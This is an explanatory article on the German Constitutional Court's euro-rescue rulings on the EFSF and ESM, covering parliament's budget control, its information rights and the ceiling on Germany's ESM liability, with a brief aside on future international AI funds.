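# Germany's Euro-Rescue Rulings, Parliament's Control of the Budget and Payments to International AI Bodies

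## The rescue funds and the German parliament's budget rights

In the euro-rescue rulings, the main ones from 2011 to 2014, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe decided how far the country may commit public money to international rescue funds. These funds lent to euro countries that could no longer borrow from private lenders at affordable interest rates. The Court allowed Germany to take part on two conditions. The Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of parliament, must approve large commitments, and Germany's total liability must stay under a ceiling unless parliament agrees to raise it. The judges derived these conditions from the principle of democracy in the German constitution, the Basic Law, so their reasoning may well apply to other treaties that require Germany to pay. These would include a future treaty on artificial intelligence that set up a joint agency or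 a shared fund, though the Court has never heard a case about one.

### The rescue of 2010 to 2012

Countries in the euro share a currency and a central bank, but each runs its own budget. The currency's founders tried to keep this arrangement stable by limiting deficits to 3% of GDP and debt to 60%. They also included a bailout prohibition, under which neither the EU nor any member state is liable for another state's debts. As the Federal Constitutional Court (2011) explained in its first full judgment on the rescue, Greece's reported deficit for 2009 turned out to be almost 13% of GDP instead of 5%, and its debt was forecast at 125% of GDP for 2010. Investors demanded ever higher interest, and on 23 April 2010 the Greek government asked the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for help.

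On 2 May the other euro states offered loans of up to 80 billion euros, alongside 30 billion from the IMF. They divided the 80 billion according to their shares in the European Central Bank's capital, which put Germany's portion at 27.92%, or about 22.4 billion euros. This money came from KfW, a state-owned development bank, rather than the federal budget, and the federal government guaranteed KfW's loans. The Bundestag passed the guarantee act on 7 May.

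By then the fear had spread well beyond Greece. On 9 May the EU's finance ministers agreed on a package of up to 750 billion euros: 60 billion that the EU itself would borrow, an expected 250 billion from the IMF, and 440 billion from a new European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF). The EFSF, a Luxembourg company planned to last three years, was to sell bonds guaranteed by the euro states and lend out the proceeds. Germany's guarantee came to 123 billion euros, and the Bundestag's budget committee could let it rise by a fifth, to 147.6 billion. Including its guarantee for the loans to Greece, Germany could be liable for roughly 170 billion euros, more than half of a year's federal budget.

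In July 2011 the leaders of the euro states gave the EFSF further tools, including the purchase of government bonds. They were already negotiating a permanent successor, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM). Finance ministers signed a first version of its treaty that same month and the final version on 2 February 2012, according to the chronology in the Federal Constitutional Court's (2014) last judgment on the fund. Unlike the EFSF, the ESM is an international financial institution with its own capital of 700 billion euros, to which every member subscribes. Germany took 27.1464% of the shares, worth 190.0248 billion euros.

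The Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German state governments, both approved the ESM treaty by two-thirds majorities on 29 June 2012. Opponents asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the Federal President from signing it. In *2 BvR 1390/12* (2012), an interim judgment of 12 September, the Court refused but set two conditions, one on a ceiling for German payments and one on keeping parliament informed. The treaty took effect on 27 September, and the ESM's governors, the finance ministers of its member states, first met on 8 October. When Cyprus needed a loan the following spring, the Bundestag voted on 18 April 2013, before the governors made their decision on 24 April.

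### When money leaves the budget

A headline figure such as 190 billion euros combines different kinds of promises. Suppose ten equally rich states share every joint cost equally. They might set up a fund without capital that borrows 500 million euros and lends it to a country in trouble, with each state guaranteeing a tenth of the debt. Or they might give the fund 500 million euros in capital, with each state paying 10 million at the start and owing another 40 million if the fund calls for it. Suppose they also run a research organisation on 30 million euros a year and a relief programme funded by gifts.

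| Commitment | When money leaves the budget | What one state pays in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Only if the borrower defaults | Nothing at first; 20 million if the borrower fails to repay 200 million |
| Paid-in capital | At the start, whatever happens later | 10 million |
| Callable capital | Only when the fund calls for it | Nothing at first; 6 million if the fund loses 60 million and calls for fresh money to replace it, with 34 million still on call |
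| Assessed contribution | Every year, as a duty of membership | 3 million; 4 million if the organisation's budget rises to 40 million |
| Voluntary contribution | When the state chooses, if it chooses | Perhaps 2 million this year and nothing the next |

A guarantee and callable capital differ legally, although they look similar in the accounts because either may cost nothing for decades. A guarantor is liable for somebody else's debt, whereas callable capital is the state's own debt to the fund, with a known maximum but no set payment date. One complainant against the ESM therefore argued that an authorisation to give guarantees was the wrong legal basis under German budget law for what was really a duty to pay.

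Germany's share in the ESM consists of 21.71712 billion euros of paid-in capital and 168.30768 billion of callable capital. The paid-in part fell due in five instalments, and the Bundestag provided for them in the federal budgets from 2012 on. For the callable part, it set no money aside but authorised the finance ministry to give guarantees. The government did not expect this capital to be called, and the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that forecast in 2014.

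A state that owes assessed contributions knows that it will pay every year, but not how much. The amount depends on a budget that the members adopt together, and where a majority can adopt it, a state that voted against it still owes its share. The regular budget of the United Nations is funded by assessed contributions, while its children's fund, UNICEF, depends on voluntary ones. A government can end a voluntary contribution by leaving it out of next year's budget. If it stops paying an assessed contribution or ignores a capital call, it breaks a treaty and may lose its vote until it pays, as happens to ESM members.

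### What the Basic Law provides

The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* has no article on rescue funds, so the Court based its rulings on provisions about elections, treaties and budgets, most of them much older than the euro.

Under Article 20, Germany is a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people, who exercise it in elections and through parliament, government and courts. Under Article 38(1), citizens elect the Bundestag by general, direct, free, equal and secret vote, and its members represent the whole people and answer only to their conscience. The Court reads Article 38 as more than a rule on how to run elections, because a vote means little if the elected parliament has given away the decisions it is there to make, especially on taxing and spending.

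Two-thirds of each chamber can amend the Basic Law, but under Article 79(3), the eternity clause, no majority may amend away certain principles, among them human dignity and democracy under Article 20. Once the Court had held that the core of the Bundestag's control over the budget was part of that democracy, politicians who disliked a ruling could no longer override it by amending the Basic Law and would need a new constitution.

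Three more articles deal with how Germany binds itself abroad. Article 59(2) sets the general rule that parliament must consent by statute, called an act of approval, before Germany ratifies a treaty that concerns its political relations or matters of federal legislation. Article 24 also requires a statute when Germany gives an international organisation sovereign powers, which are powers to take decisions that directly bind people inside Germany. A treaty that obliges Germany only to cooperate or to pay falls under Article 59(2) alone.

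Article 23 sets special rules for the European Union. Parliament can transfer powers to the Union by statute with the Bundesrat's consent, but it needs two-thirds majorities if the transfer changes the content of the Basic Law. No transfer may breach the eternity clause. The government must also inform the Bundestag about EU matters fully and as early as possible. The ESM did not fit neatly under any of these rules because its members founded it by a treaty among themselves, outside the EU's own treaties. The Federal Constitutional Court nevertheless treated the ESM's work as an EU matter for the purposes of the duty to inform.

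Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the Bundestag and one of the complainants in the 2011 case, objected that parliament had passed no act approving the May 2010 decision that led to the EFSF. The federal government replied that the decision was not an agreement under international law. The Federal Constitutional Court did not settle this question and reviewed only the two German guarantee acts and their effect on the Bundestag's budget powers.

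Under Article 110, the federal budget has to contain all expected revenue and spending, and parliament adopts it as a statute before the year begins. The forecast must be honest, so it has to include any payment the government can foresee. If new needs arise during the year, the government has to submit a supplementary budget. In an emergency, when parliament would act too late, Article 112 allows the finance minister alone to approve spending that is both unforeseen and unavoidable. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court doubted that this power would always help with an urgent capital call from the ESM, payable within seven days, because the legal basis and the maximum sum were known from the start. A supplementary budget might also come too late, since the Bundesrat alone may take three weeks to comment on one.

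Article 115 requires a statute before the government borrows or gives a guarantee, and the statute must state the amount or make it possible to calculate. In 2009 parliament tightened the limits on new borrowing with a rule known as the debt brake, but Article 115 contains no explicit cap on guarantees. The Bundestag could therefore authorise 123 billion euros in guarantees for the EFSF in an act of two sections. In 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether the debt brake implies some upper limit on guarantees.

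### Two routes to the Court

Anyone may lodge a constitutional complaint claiming that German public authority has violated one of their fundamental rights, or a right of equal rank such as the right to vote. The violation must affect the complainant personally, directly and at present, so a citizen cannot use the complaint to challenge a statute merely for being unwise or unlawful.

In 2010 Gauweiler and a group of five others, among them the economists Wilhelm Hankel and Joachim Starbatty, argued that guarantees on this scale emptied their vote of content. The Federal Constitutional Court examined that argument but threw out nearly all the others. It did not examine the claim that inflation would reduce the value of their property, because they had not shown a large enough effect on prices. They could not challenge the decisions of EU ministers or the European Central Bank's bond purchases,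 because German authorities had not taken those measures. The court's Senate admitted the argument about the vote by seven votes to one, and whether voters should be able to sue in this way remains in dispute.

The Court had already admitted complaints of this type against transfers of power to the EU, in its judgments on the Maastricht and Lisbon treaties. In a 2011 briefing for the Bundestag's research service, Birgit Schröder and Kristin Rohleder pointed out that the judges had now extended the protection of the vote to arrangements between governments. It is less clear how far that extension goes, because the judges spoke of treaty commitments with an institutional connection to the EU, which the EFSF had and many international organisations do not. Complaints of this type have proved popular, and one of those against the ESM in 2012 had more than 11,700 complainants.

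The second route, the *Organstreit*, is a dispute between constitutional organs over who holds which powers. Citizens cannot bring one, but a parliamentary group can, which in practice means the members of one party in the Bundestag. The group may sue for its own rights or on behalf of the Bundestag, even against the will of the majority. Die Linke, a left-wing opposition party, brought such a case over the ESM, naming the Bundestag as respondent and arguing that the majority had given up parliament's budget powers. The Greens won a case against the federal government over the information it owed parliament about the same fund, as the Court announced in the press release *Successful applications in Organstreit proceedings regarding the “ESM/Euro Plus Pact”* (2012).

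Several applicants complained that the Bundestag had left certain ESM decisions to its budget committee instead of the full chamber. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to examine this complaint in 2014. It held that voters have no say in how parliament divides up its own work, and that a parliamentary group is not treated unequally as long as the committee mirrors the strength of the groups. Only the members who do not sit on the committee could have sued, each for their own rights.

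On either route, an applicant can also ask for a temporary injunction. This is important for treaties, because a state that has ratified a treaty is bound to its partners even if its own constitutional court later finds the treaty unconstitutional.

The main rulings, all by the Court's Second Senate, are these:

- 7 May 2010: order refusing an injunction against the Greek guarantee act
- 9 June 2010: order refusing an injunction against the EFSF guarantee act
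- 7 September 2011 (2 BvR 987/10 and others): judgment on the Greek loans and the EFSF
- 28 February 2012 (2 BvE 8/11): judgment on a small special committee for confidential EFSF decisions
- 19 June 2012 (2 BvE 4/11): judgment on the government's duty to inform the Bundestag about the ESM
- 12 September 2012 (2 BvR 1390/12 and others): interim judgment on the ESM treaty
- 18 March 2014 (2 BvR 1390/12 and others): final judgment on the ESM treaty
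- 6 December 2022 (2 BvR 547/21 and another): judgment on joint EU borrowing after the pandemic

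## The Court's position in the EFSF ruling of 2011

In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 September 2011* (2011), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the complainants of 2010. It upheld the guarantee acts for Greece and the EFSF, correcting one sentence of the second. It also set limits on how the Bundestag may use its power over the budget, and those limits outlasted the EFSF. When he announced the decision, the Court's president, Andreas Voßkuhle, warned against mistaking it for a constitutional blank cheque for further rescue packages. The Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, recorded his warning in *Die Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zum Euro-Rettungsschirm* (2011), a briefing it completed a week later.

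### From the right to vote to the budget

The Bundestag and the federal government argued that Parliament had passed the acts by majority vote and transferred no powers to anyone, so it had used its budget power without losing any of it. In their view, Article 38 may protect voters from a parliament that hands its powers to the EU, but not from an elected parliament's own decisions.

The judges replied that elections not only appoint lawful officeholders but also let citizens govern themselves, which is possible only if the parliament they elect still makes the central political decisions. A treaty that transfers powers to the EU can take such decisions away from parliament. The judges held that a guarantee may have the same effect if the sum is large enough and others control when it falls due, because it commits money before later parliaments can decide how to spend it.

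The Court treated the budget as central to what voters must be able to influence. Revenue has to cover all the tasks of the state, so money spent on one task is unavailable for others, and parliament has to weigh each task against the rest. The yearly budget debate therefore serves as a general debate on government policy. Parliament also uses the budget to supervise the government and to spread public burdens equally among citizens.

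This gives voters only a narrow right. They cannot ask the Court to review majority decisions in general, or to review ordinary state guarantees, which carry no unusual risk for the budget. The guarantees for euro states were different because whether Germany had to pay might depend on another state's conduct. Legal scholars such as Christian Tomuschat and Brun-Otto Bryde had criticised this use of Article 38 since the Maastricht judgment of 1993. The judges cited these critics but did not change their position. They argued that citizens would permanently lose their influence if parliament abandoned the core of political self-determination, and that citizens must be able to defend themselves in court before that happens.

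Voters brought the case through constitutional complaints. Sebastian Recker, in *Casenote* (2011), pointed to a more obvious procedure that nobody used, in which the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members ask the Court to review a statute. In his account, the judges had to stretch the constitutional complaint to reach the question, and by doing so compensated citizens for the influence they lose when powers move to international bodies. He also reported that the judges unanimously rejected the complaints, although they had split over whether to admit them.

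### Why parliament may not give the power away

The Court held that the Bundestag cannot give up its budget power, even by statute, because doing so would bind future parliaments.

Suppose the Bundestag elected in 2009 lets the finance minister guarantee any debt of any euro state, without limit. Five years later, after another election, three states default and their creditors present Germany with bills worth a year's tax revenue. The new Bundestag can repeal the authorisation, but it cannot withdraw guarantees that creditors already hold. It can only carry out what others have decided and find the money, even if most of its members campaigned against the policy.

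The judges therefore said that the prohibition preserves parliament's power instead of restricting it. They saw the same idea in the debt brake of 2009, through which parliament had accepted a noticeable limit on its borrowing to keep its long-term freedom of action. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because parliament itself wrote the debt brake into the Basic Law, whereas the judges derived the limit on guarantees from the principle of democracy, which no majority can remove by amendment.

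The Basic Law is open to international cooperation. In the judges' view, even a large financial commitment abroad leaves the Bundestag's budget power intact, as long as the Bundestag still decides freely on revenue and spending and permanently remains "the master of its decisions".

The judges saw no conflict with EU law. They argued that the European treaties presuppose national control of national budgets, because they rule out liability for other states' debts, bar the European Central Bank from buying bonds directly from governments and require sound budgets. Germany had agreed to a monetary union on these terms when it approved the Maastricht Treaty, and the judges concluded that this approval still protected the country from sliding into a community of shared liability that nobody could control.

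### The rules for later commitments

Parliament may not pass its budget responsibility to others through imprecise authorisations. An act that let the government guarantee whatever sums it considered necessary would break this rule. The act on Greece, by contrast, named the borrower, capped the guarantee at 22.4 billion euros, stated the guarantee's purpose and tied it to a programme that Greece had agreed with the IMF and the European Commission. Because the act settled these terms in advance, the judges accepted that the government only had to keep the budget committee informed while carrying it out.

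The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 28 February 2012* (2012) made this rule stricter for guarantees so large that a payout could seriously narrow parliament's future choices. Besides setting a maximum amount for these guarantees, parliament must limit the risk, for instance by writing criteria into the statute and reserving the essential later decisions for itself. The less precise the statute is, the more parliament has to take part afterwards.

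Parliament may also not expose itself to a mechanism that can bring incalculable burdens without its prior consent. The danger may lie in the mechanism's overall design or only in the combined effect of several measures, and the burden can be lost revenue as well as spending. A treaty that obliged Germany to forgo part of a tax could therefore fall under the rule. The Federal Constitutional Court's own summary, *Constitutional complaints lodged against aid measures for Greece and against the euro* (2011), states that parliament must also ensure that its binding approval will be necessary again after the initial approval.

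Under a stricter rule, Germany may not join a permanent mechanism created by treaty if it amounts to liability for what other states freely decide, especially if the consequences are hard to calculate. German voters cannot remove another country's government, so a permanent duty to cover its debts would make them pay for policies they cannot control. The judges made no exception for parliamentary consent, which suggests that a Bundestag vote could not make such a treaty constitutional.

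The EFSF was temporary, and Germany could give guarantees for it only until 30 June 2013, which counted in the EFSF's favour. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, told the judges it would be critical of turning the EFSF into a long-term support facility, because governments would then feel less responsible for their own finances. In 2012, the Federal Constitutional Court allowed Germany to ratify the permanent ESM only with a secure limit on German liability.

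The Bundestag must specifically approve every large measure of aid that Germany gives in a spirit of solidarity and that involves public spending at the international or EU level. Even after agreeing to set up a rescue fund, it must vote separately on each large loan to a country. The judges did not say how much money makes a measure large, and it is unclear how far the rule applies beyond the EU.

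Some commitments are so large that they may change parliament's power over the budget. The judges mentioned guarantees that could endanger budget autonomy if Germany had to honour them, and participation in equivalent safety funds. In these cases parliament must also keep enough influence over how the fund uses the money. A country could get help from the EFSF only under an economic programme approved by mutual agreement among the euro states, so the German government could block a programme it disliked. The Bundestag's influence therefore depended on how far it could bind the government.

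### How large a guarantee may be

These rules mostly concern how parliament decides, but the complainants also objected to the size of the guarantees. Gauweiler argued that Article 115 permits guarantees only on the scale of customary budget items, and that its drafters were not thinking of guarantees as large as half a federal budget.

The EFSF guarantee of up to 147.6 billion euros and the Greek guarantee of 22.4 billion together came to 170 billion. Germany's liability could be higher, because interest and costs did not count towards the maximum under either act. Even without them, the total was far larger than the biggest item in the federal budget and well over half of the whole budget.

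The Federal Constitutional Court held that this comparison was not decisive. If democracy sets an upper limit at all, a guarantee exceeds it only if a payout would mean that budget autonomy "effectively failed" for an appreciable period, not if it would merely restrict that autonomy. The German phrase, *praktisch leerliefe*, quoted in a briefing by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, suggests that budget autonomy would continue but be empty. The test therefore depends on what parliament could still decide after paying, rather than on the size of the sum.

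Parliament expected that Germany could cope even with the loss of all 170 billion euros by raising revenue, cutting spending and selling long-term bonds. The judges accepted this, while acknowledging that it might reduce the country's growth and creditworthiness. Long-term borrowing would let Germany spread the loss over many years. Over thirty years, for example, 170 billion euros comes to about 5.7 billion a year before interest. Parliament would face unwelcome choices about how to cover that amount, but it could still make them. If Germany had to pay at once and could no longer borrow, the debt might absorb nearly all the money over which parliament has discretion.

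The judges were cautious about enforcing even this remote limit. They questioned whether the principle of democracy yields a cap that a court can apply, and said they would in any case intervene only if parliament had manifestly overstepped extreme limits. The complainants considered such a limit almost meaningless.

Parliament also has a margin of appreciation, meaning room for its own judgement, in assessing how likely Germany is to have to pay under a guarantee, how sound the federal budget will be and how much the economy can bear. The judges refused to replace these assessments with their own because voters have given the task to parliament. This restraint fits the rest of the ruling, since a court that set the permissible sum itself would be taking over part of the budget power it meant to protect.

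The economic evidence before the judges also made it hard to call parliament's assessment absurd. The Bundesbank considered the May 2010 decisions economically defensible on the whole, because the financial sector was fragile and the euro states needed time for reforms. It added that the decisions put considerable strain on the foundations of the monetary union.

### From seeking agreement to obtaining consent

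The judges objected to one sentence in the EFSF act. It required the government to try to reach an agreement with the budget committee before giving a guarantee, but allowed it to go ahead without one. Gauweiler had complained that this left the government to decide alone on a sum half the size of the federal budget.

The judges largely agreed with him on this point. The act limited the amount, purpose and period of the guarantees, but unlike the Greek act, it did not name the country that would benefit, and parliament could not know in advance which programmes it would be supporting. The judges found that these limits, together with a mere duty to seek agreement, would not secure parliament's continuing influence.

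The Court interpreted the sentence in conformity with the constitution rather than declaring it void. It kept the sentence in force but prescribed the reading that makes it constitutional. From then on, the duty to seek agreement counted as a duty to obtain the budget committee's prior consent.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages noted that the judges left one exception in place. The government could still give a guarantee before reaching agreement with the budget committee if compelling reasons made this necessary, but it then had to inform the committee without delay and explain in detail why it could not have waited. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste also noted a gap in the ruling. The judges required the budget committee's consent under the EFSF act but elsewhere referred only to the Bundestag, so parliament would have to decide which of its bodies should approve future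 aid.

### The panel of nine

Parliament responded with an amendment of 9 October 2011, which also raised the basic guarantee for the EFSF to 211 billion euros. When an EFSF decision affected the Bundestag's overall budgetary responsibility, Germany's representative now had to vote against it, and could not abstain, unless the Bundestag had first voted in favour. This rule covered new aid agreements and major changes to existing ones.

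The amendment made an exception for urgent or confidential matters, which a small panel chosen from the budget committee would decide in place of the whole Bundestag. It treated three kinds of aid as normally urgent or confidential: precautionary credit lines, loans for rescuing banks, and EFSF purchases of government bonds on the secondary market, meaning from investors rather than the issuing state.

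The Bundestag elected nine members to the panel on 26 October. Two Bundestag members who were not on the panel sued, and a day later the Federal Constitutional Court barred the panel from acting until the case was decided. The two relied on their rights as members of parliament, who all represent the people equally, whereas the complainants of 2010 had sued as voters.

On 28 February 2012 the judges unanimously rejected most of the arrangement in the new act, although the Bundestag had a reasonable defence. Under the old act, the government could give an urgent guarantee alone and inform the committee afterwards, and the Court had accepted this. The new act required at least nine elected members to agree first.

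The Court reasoned that parliament represents the people through all its members, who normally debate and decide on the budget in public. With nine members deciding, 611 of the 620 could neither speak nor vote on commitments that might total billions of euros. Parliament may exclude members in this way only to protect something of equal constitutional weight, such as its own ability to function, and only as far as absolutely necessary.

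The Federal Constitutional Court found that urgency did not justify the panel, pointing out that EFSF aid takes a good deal of preparation anyway. If the full chamber could not meet in time, the budget committee might be able to. The committee had 41 members, needed only 21 of them to take a decision and could call on substitutes. The panel had no substitutes, so a few absences might have left it unable to decide.

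The need for secrecy justified leaving the decision to a smaller group in one case, the purchase of bonds on the secondary market. Wolfgang Schäuble, the finance minister, and Peter Altmaier, a member of the Bundestag, convinced the judges that such a purchase would fail if even the plan for it became known. Parliament would therefore have to conceal that it was deliberating at all, which is difficult with more than forty people in the room. The other two kinds of aid needed no such secrecy. A state has to apply for a precautionary credit line, and the public will usually notice the application. The EFSF would lend money for banks only after two other attempts to recapitalise them had failed.

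The judges added safeguards even for secret bond purchases. The panel had to reflect the strength of the parliamentary groups. The one elected in October did not, because the Christian Democrats had three seats instead of the four they were due under the usual formula, and the liberal FDP had two instead of one. Once the reasons for secrecy had passed, the government also had to inform the whole Bundestag without being asked.

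In principle, the full Bundestag must approve such guarantees. The judges explained that they had accepted approval by the budget committee in 2011 because the EFSF guarantees of that time were subject to statutory requirements, strict conditions and a short time limit.

### What parliament must know, and when

A right to consent is of little use if members learn of a commitment only when it is too late to change it. This nearly happened during the ESM negotiations. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 19 June 2012* (2012), the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the events of early 2011 and found that the government had repeatedly violated the Bundestag's right to information.

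In January 2011 the Bundestag asked the finance ministry for documents on the planned fund, the ESM, after newspapers had reported on some of them. An official replied that the ESM was a project of the euro states and not of the EU. By 21 February the government had a European Commission text on which the negotiations were based. The Bundestag had asked for such papers, but the ministry answered that committees would receive only oral reports on meetings of the euro finance ministers. A draft treaty dated 6 April reached the members through informal sources. The government sent them a draft only in mid-May, after the finance ministers had discussed it.

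Chancellor Angela Merkel told the Bundestag's EU committee that events were changing daily, so the government could offer only information with a "finite half-life". The judges did not accept this as an excuse. They held that the government must send updates when drafts change and may not wait until the result is fixed.

Article 23 requires the government to inform the Bundestag at the earliest possible date. The judges held that the information must arrive early enough for members to consider the matter in depth and prepare an opinion before the government makes a declaration to its partners, especially a binding one. It should normally be in writing and must go to the Bundestag as a whole, so an oral briefing for a few committee spokespersons does not satisfy the duty.

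The government must give parliament more information the more complex a project is, the more it affects parliament's powers and the further the talks have progressed. Because the ESM concerned parliament's overall budgetary responsibility, the government had to give the Bundestag almost everything it had, including informal papers, reports on meetings and its own negotiating positions. Members can receive confidential papers under parliament's secrecy rules.

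The drafting history of Article 23 supports this strict reading. Before 1992 the Bundestag often heard of European legislation only after the ministers had adopted it. When parliament drafted the new article, some members wanted its opinions to bind the government. The government resisted, and the members secured only a requirement that it take those opinions into account. In return they insisted on strong rights to information and rejected the phrase "in good time" as too vague.

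The government may still keep its internal deliberations confidential until it has a position firm enough to announce or to take into talks with others. In early February 2011, for example, Germany and France proposed a pact on competitiveness. The German government argued that it had not yet agreed on the content, but its spokesman had already announced the plan to the press, so the judges held that it should have given the Bundestag at least an outline before the summit. Parliament received the official draft on 11 March, the day the euro leaders adopted the pact.

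All of this applies only to EU matters. To decide whether the ESM was one, the Federal Constitutional Court considered the fund's features together. The fund was to rest on an amendment of the EU treaties, gave tasks to the European Commission and the European Central Bank, supported the common currency and was open only to euro states. With other treaties, the Bundestag usually sees a finished text that it can accept or reject, and the judges expressly left open how much the government must tell it during the negotiations.

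## How the ESM rulings fixed a ceiling

The ESM was harder to reconcile with the rules of 2011 than the EFSF. It has no end date, its managing director can require Germany to pay within seven days, and solvent members may have to pay more when others default. The judges still let Germany join because they concluded that these obligations were limited to a total of 190.0248 billion euros, Germany's share of the fund's capital. They could not be certain that the other members read the treaty the same way, so they required Germany to settle the point with them before ratifying.

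The 2012 interim judgment rested on a summary review of the ESM treaty. In the final judgment of 2014, the judges confirmed that review and answered the questions it had left open, above all whether Germany could be sure of paying the fund on time. In both judgments they also accepted an amendment to the EU treaties that allows the euro states to set up such a fund. The amendment does not itself transfer any money, and each state still decides whether to join.

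### The limit in Article 8(5)

The ESM started with 700 billion euros in capital, of which 80 billion was paid-in and 620 billion callable. In Article 8(4) of the treaty, the members promise "irrevocably and unconditionally" to provide their portions. Article 8(5) limits each member's liability, in all circumstances, to its portion of the capital at the issue price. It also says that membership does not make a member liable for the ESM's own debts, so an investor who holds an ESM bond can claim payment only from the ESM. The ESM can then call on Germany for any part of the German portion that is still unpaid.

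At the hearing in July 2012, the finance minister and the president of the Federal Audit Office told the judges that Article 8(5) rules out any burden above 190.0248 billion euros. The Bundestag had approved the treaty on the same understanding. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that this was the likely meaning, but checked whether the other payment clauses might undermine the limit.

The first doubt concerned the words "issue price". Each ESM share has a nominal value of 100,000 euros, but in special circumstances the fund's governors may issue new shares at a different price. If Germany took 10,000 new shares at 120,000 euros each, it would owe 1.2 billion euros for capital with a nominal value of 1 billion. The judges found this harmless for Germany's initial shares, because the treaty fixes their price at the nominal value. A higher price is possible only for shares issued in a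 later capital increase, and the German governor can veto both the increase and the price.

The German statute on the ESM did not explicitly require the Bundestag to approve such a price. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court read that requirement into a general clause of the statute, under which the full chamber must make any decision that affects parliament's overall budgetary responsibility. The court added that an ordinary vote of the chamber is enough and that no new statute is needed.

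### Who can call the money

Article 9 of the ESM treaty provides for three kinds of capital call. The treaty itself sets the seven-day limit, and the ESM's terms of October 2012 set the four-month limits.

| Clause | Who decides | When | Time to pay | German veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(1) | The Board of Governors (the finance ministers), unanimously | At any time | At most four months | Yes |
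| Article 9(2) | The Board of Directors (senior officials whom the ministers appoint), by simple majority | When losses have reduced the paid-in capital | At most four months | No |
| Article 9(3) | The managing director alone | When the ESM might otherwise fail to pay a creditor | Seven days | No |

Under Article 25, the ESM covers a loss first from its reserve fund, then from the paid-in capital and finally by calling unpaid capital. If it loses 5 billion euros more than its reserves can cover, the paid-in capital falls from 80 to 75 billion, and the directors can call 5 billion to restore it. Germany would owe about 1.36 billion of that, even if its director had voted against the call. A call by the managing director could be much larger, because it may cover any debt the ESM has to pay, and Article 9(3) sets no maximum of its own.

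The judges reasoned that the Bundestag has already consented by the time a call under Article 9(2) or 9(3) arrives, so such calls do not break their rule against incalculable burdens without parliament's consent. The Bundestag approved Germany's total subscription in advance, and it votes on every rescue loan before the German governor may agree to it. By deciding on a loan's size, conditions and duration, it influences how likely the ESM is to lose money and how much it could lose.

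The argument is weaker for losses from the ESM's own borrowing and investments. The Bundestag does not vote on these transactions, although its budget committee must approve changes to the guidelines for them. The government expected no such losses because other international financial institutions had not suffered any. The judges deferred to this forecast. For both kinds of loss, the argument depends on the ceiling. If nobody knew how much the ESM could call from Germany, the Bundestag's advance consent would be the kind of imprecise authorisation that the judges had prohibited in 2011.

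### When other members cannot pay

The most difficult clause was Article 25(2). If a member fails to pay a call under Article 9(2) or 9(3), the ESM makes a "revised increased" call on all members so that it still receives the full sum. The defaulting member still owes its share and may have to pay interest. Once it pays, the ESM returns the excess to the other members.

If the ESM calls 100 billion euros, Germany, with 27.1464% of the shares, owes 27.1 billion. If members with 30% of the shares default, Germany holds 27.1464/70, or about 38.8%, of the remaining shares. It then pays 38.8 billion if the solvent members divide the whole sum in proportion to their shares. This is still far below Germany's 168.3 billion of callable capital, so the ceiling does not reduce the payment.

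The ceiling becomes important if the ESM calls all 620 billion euros:

- Germany's normal portion is 27.1464% of 620 billion, or 168.3 billion.
- After the default, a proportional division would ask Germany for 27.1464/70 of 620 billion, or about 240 billion.
- With the ceiling, Germany pays 168.3 billion and no more.

The other solvent members have ceilings too, so the ESM would collect only 434 billion euros, leaving it 186 billion short. With defaults on this scale, the solvent members can cover the missing money for any call of up to 434 billion. For a larger call, the ESM needs a capital increase. Defaults of 30% would require a catastrophe, but they might involve only a few states, since Italy and Spain alone now hold about 29% of the shares.

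The judges thought the ceiling probably applied even in this case. Articles 9(2) and 9(3) allow the ESM to call only "authorised unpaid capital", and a member that has paid for all its shares has none left. A ceiling that disappeared whenever other members defaulted would also serve little purpose. The judges found it hard to believe that Article 8(5) protects members only against the ESM's creditors and not against the ESM itself, because the treaty makes no member liable to those creditors anyway.

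The hearing had shown, however, that a lawyer could make a respectable case for the 240 billion. Article 25(2) contains no limit, and its stated purpose is to ensure that the ESM receives all the money it needs. Because the ESM must return the excess once the defaulting member pays, the lawyer could describe the extra payment as an advance that does not count towards the ceiling. The lawyer could also argue that the clause is meant to prevent a default, and that the ESM might default on its bonds if Germany could refuse to pay more until a capital increase took effect.

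The judges did not find these arguments convincing, but they considered it a problem that anyone could seriously make them. The Basic Law requires a clear and definitive limit on the burden on the budget, and a German court cannot impose its reading of a treaty on the other members. In a dispute between Germany and the ESM, the governors decide first and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision.

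The complainants also feared that the ESM would borrow from the European Central Bank and so finance governments with central bank money. The judges required no clarification on this point. EU law forbids the bank to lend to a public institution such as the ESM, as the bank itself had said in 2011. The judges concluded that the treaty could only be read as excluding such loans.

### The declarations of 27 September 2012

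In 2011 the judges had resolved the problems with a German statute by prescribing how to read it. They could not do this with a treaty among 17 states, so they allowed Germany to ratify only if it secured their reading under international law. Under that reading, no clause could require Germany to pay more than its amount in Annex II, the treaty's list of subscriptions, without the German representative's agreement. Germany also had to make clear that it did not want to be bound by the treaty at all if this reservation proved ineffective.

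The finance ministry drafted a declaration for all the members and informed the Bundestag on 21 September. Gauweiler asked the Court for an order to enforce the conditions, but the judges refused on 26 September because they saw no need for one. The members' representatives agreed on the text in Brussels the same day. Cyprus submitted it for all of them on 27 September, when the treaty took effect, and Germany submitted its own declaration repeating the wording.

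Under the joint declaration, no provision of the treaty may lead to payment obligations above a member's portion of the capital in Annex II unless the member's representative agrees beforehand, with due regard to national procedures. The members called this an essential basis of their consent to the treaty. In the example, the ESM therefore cannot demand 240 billion euros from Germany, nor can it demand more than their own portions from the other solvent members.

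One complainant doubted that a declaration by Germany alone could have this effect in international law. The judges did not have to decide the question, because all the members had made the same declaration, and the parties to a treaty can agree on what it means. The ESM has also accepted the limit. In its press release on the final judgment, *Klaus Regling welcomes German Constitutional Court's ruling* (2014), it put Germany's liabilities under the treaty at 190 billion euros.

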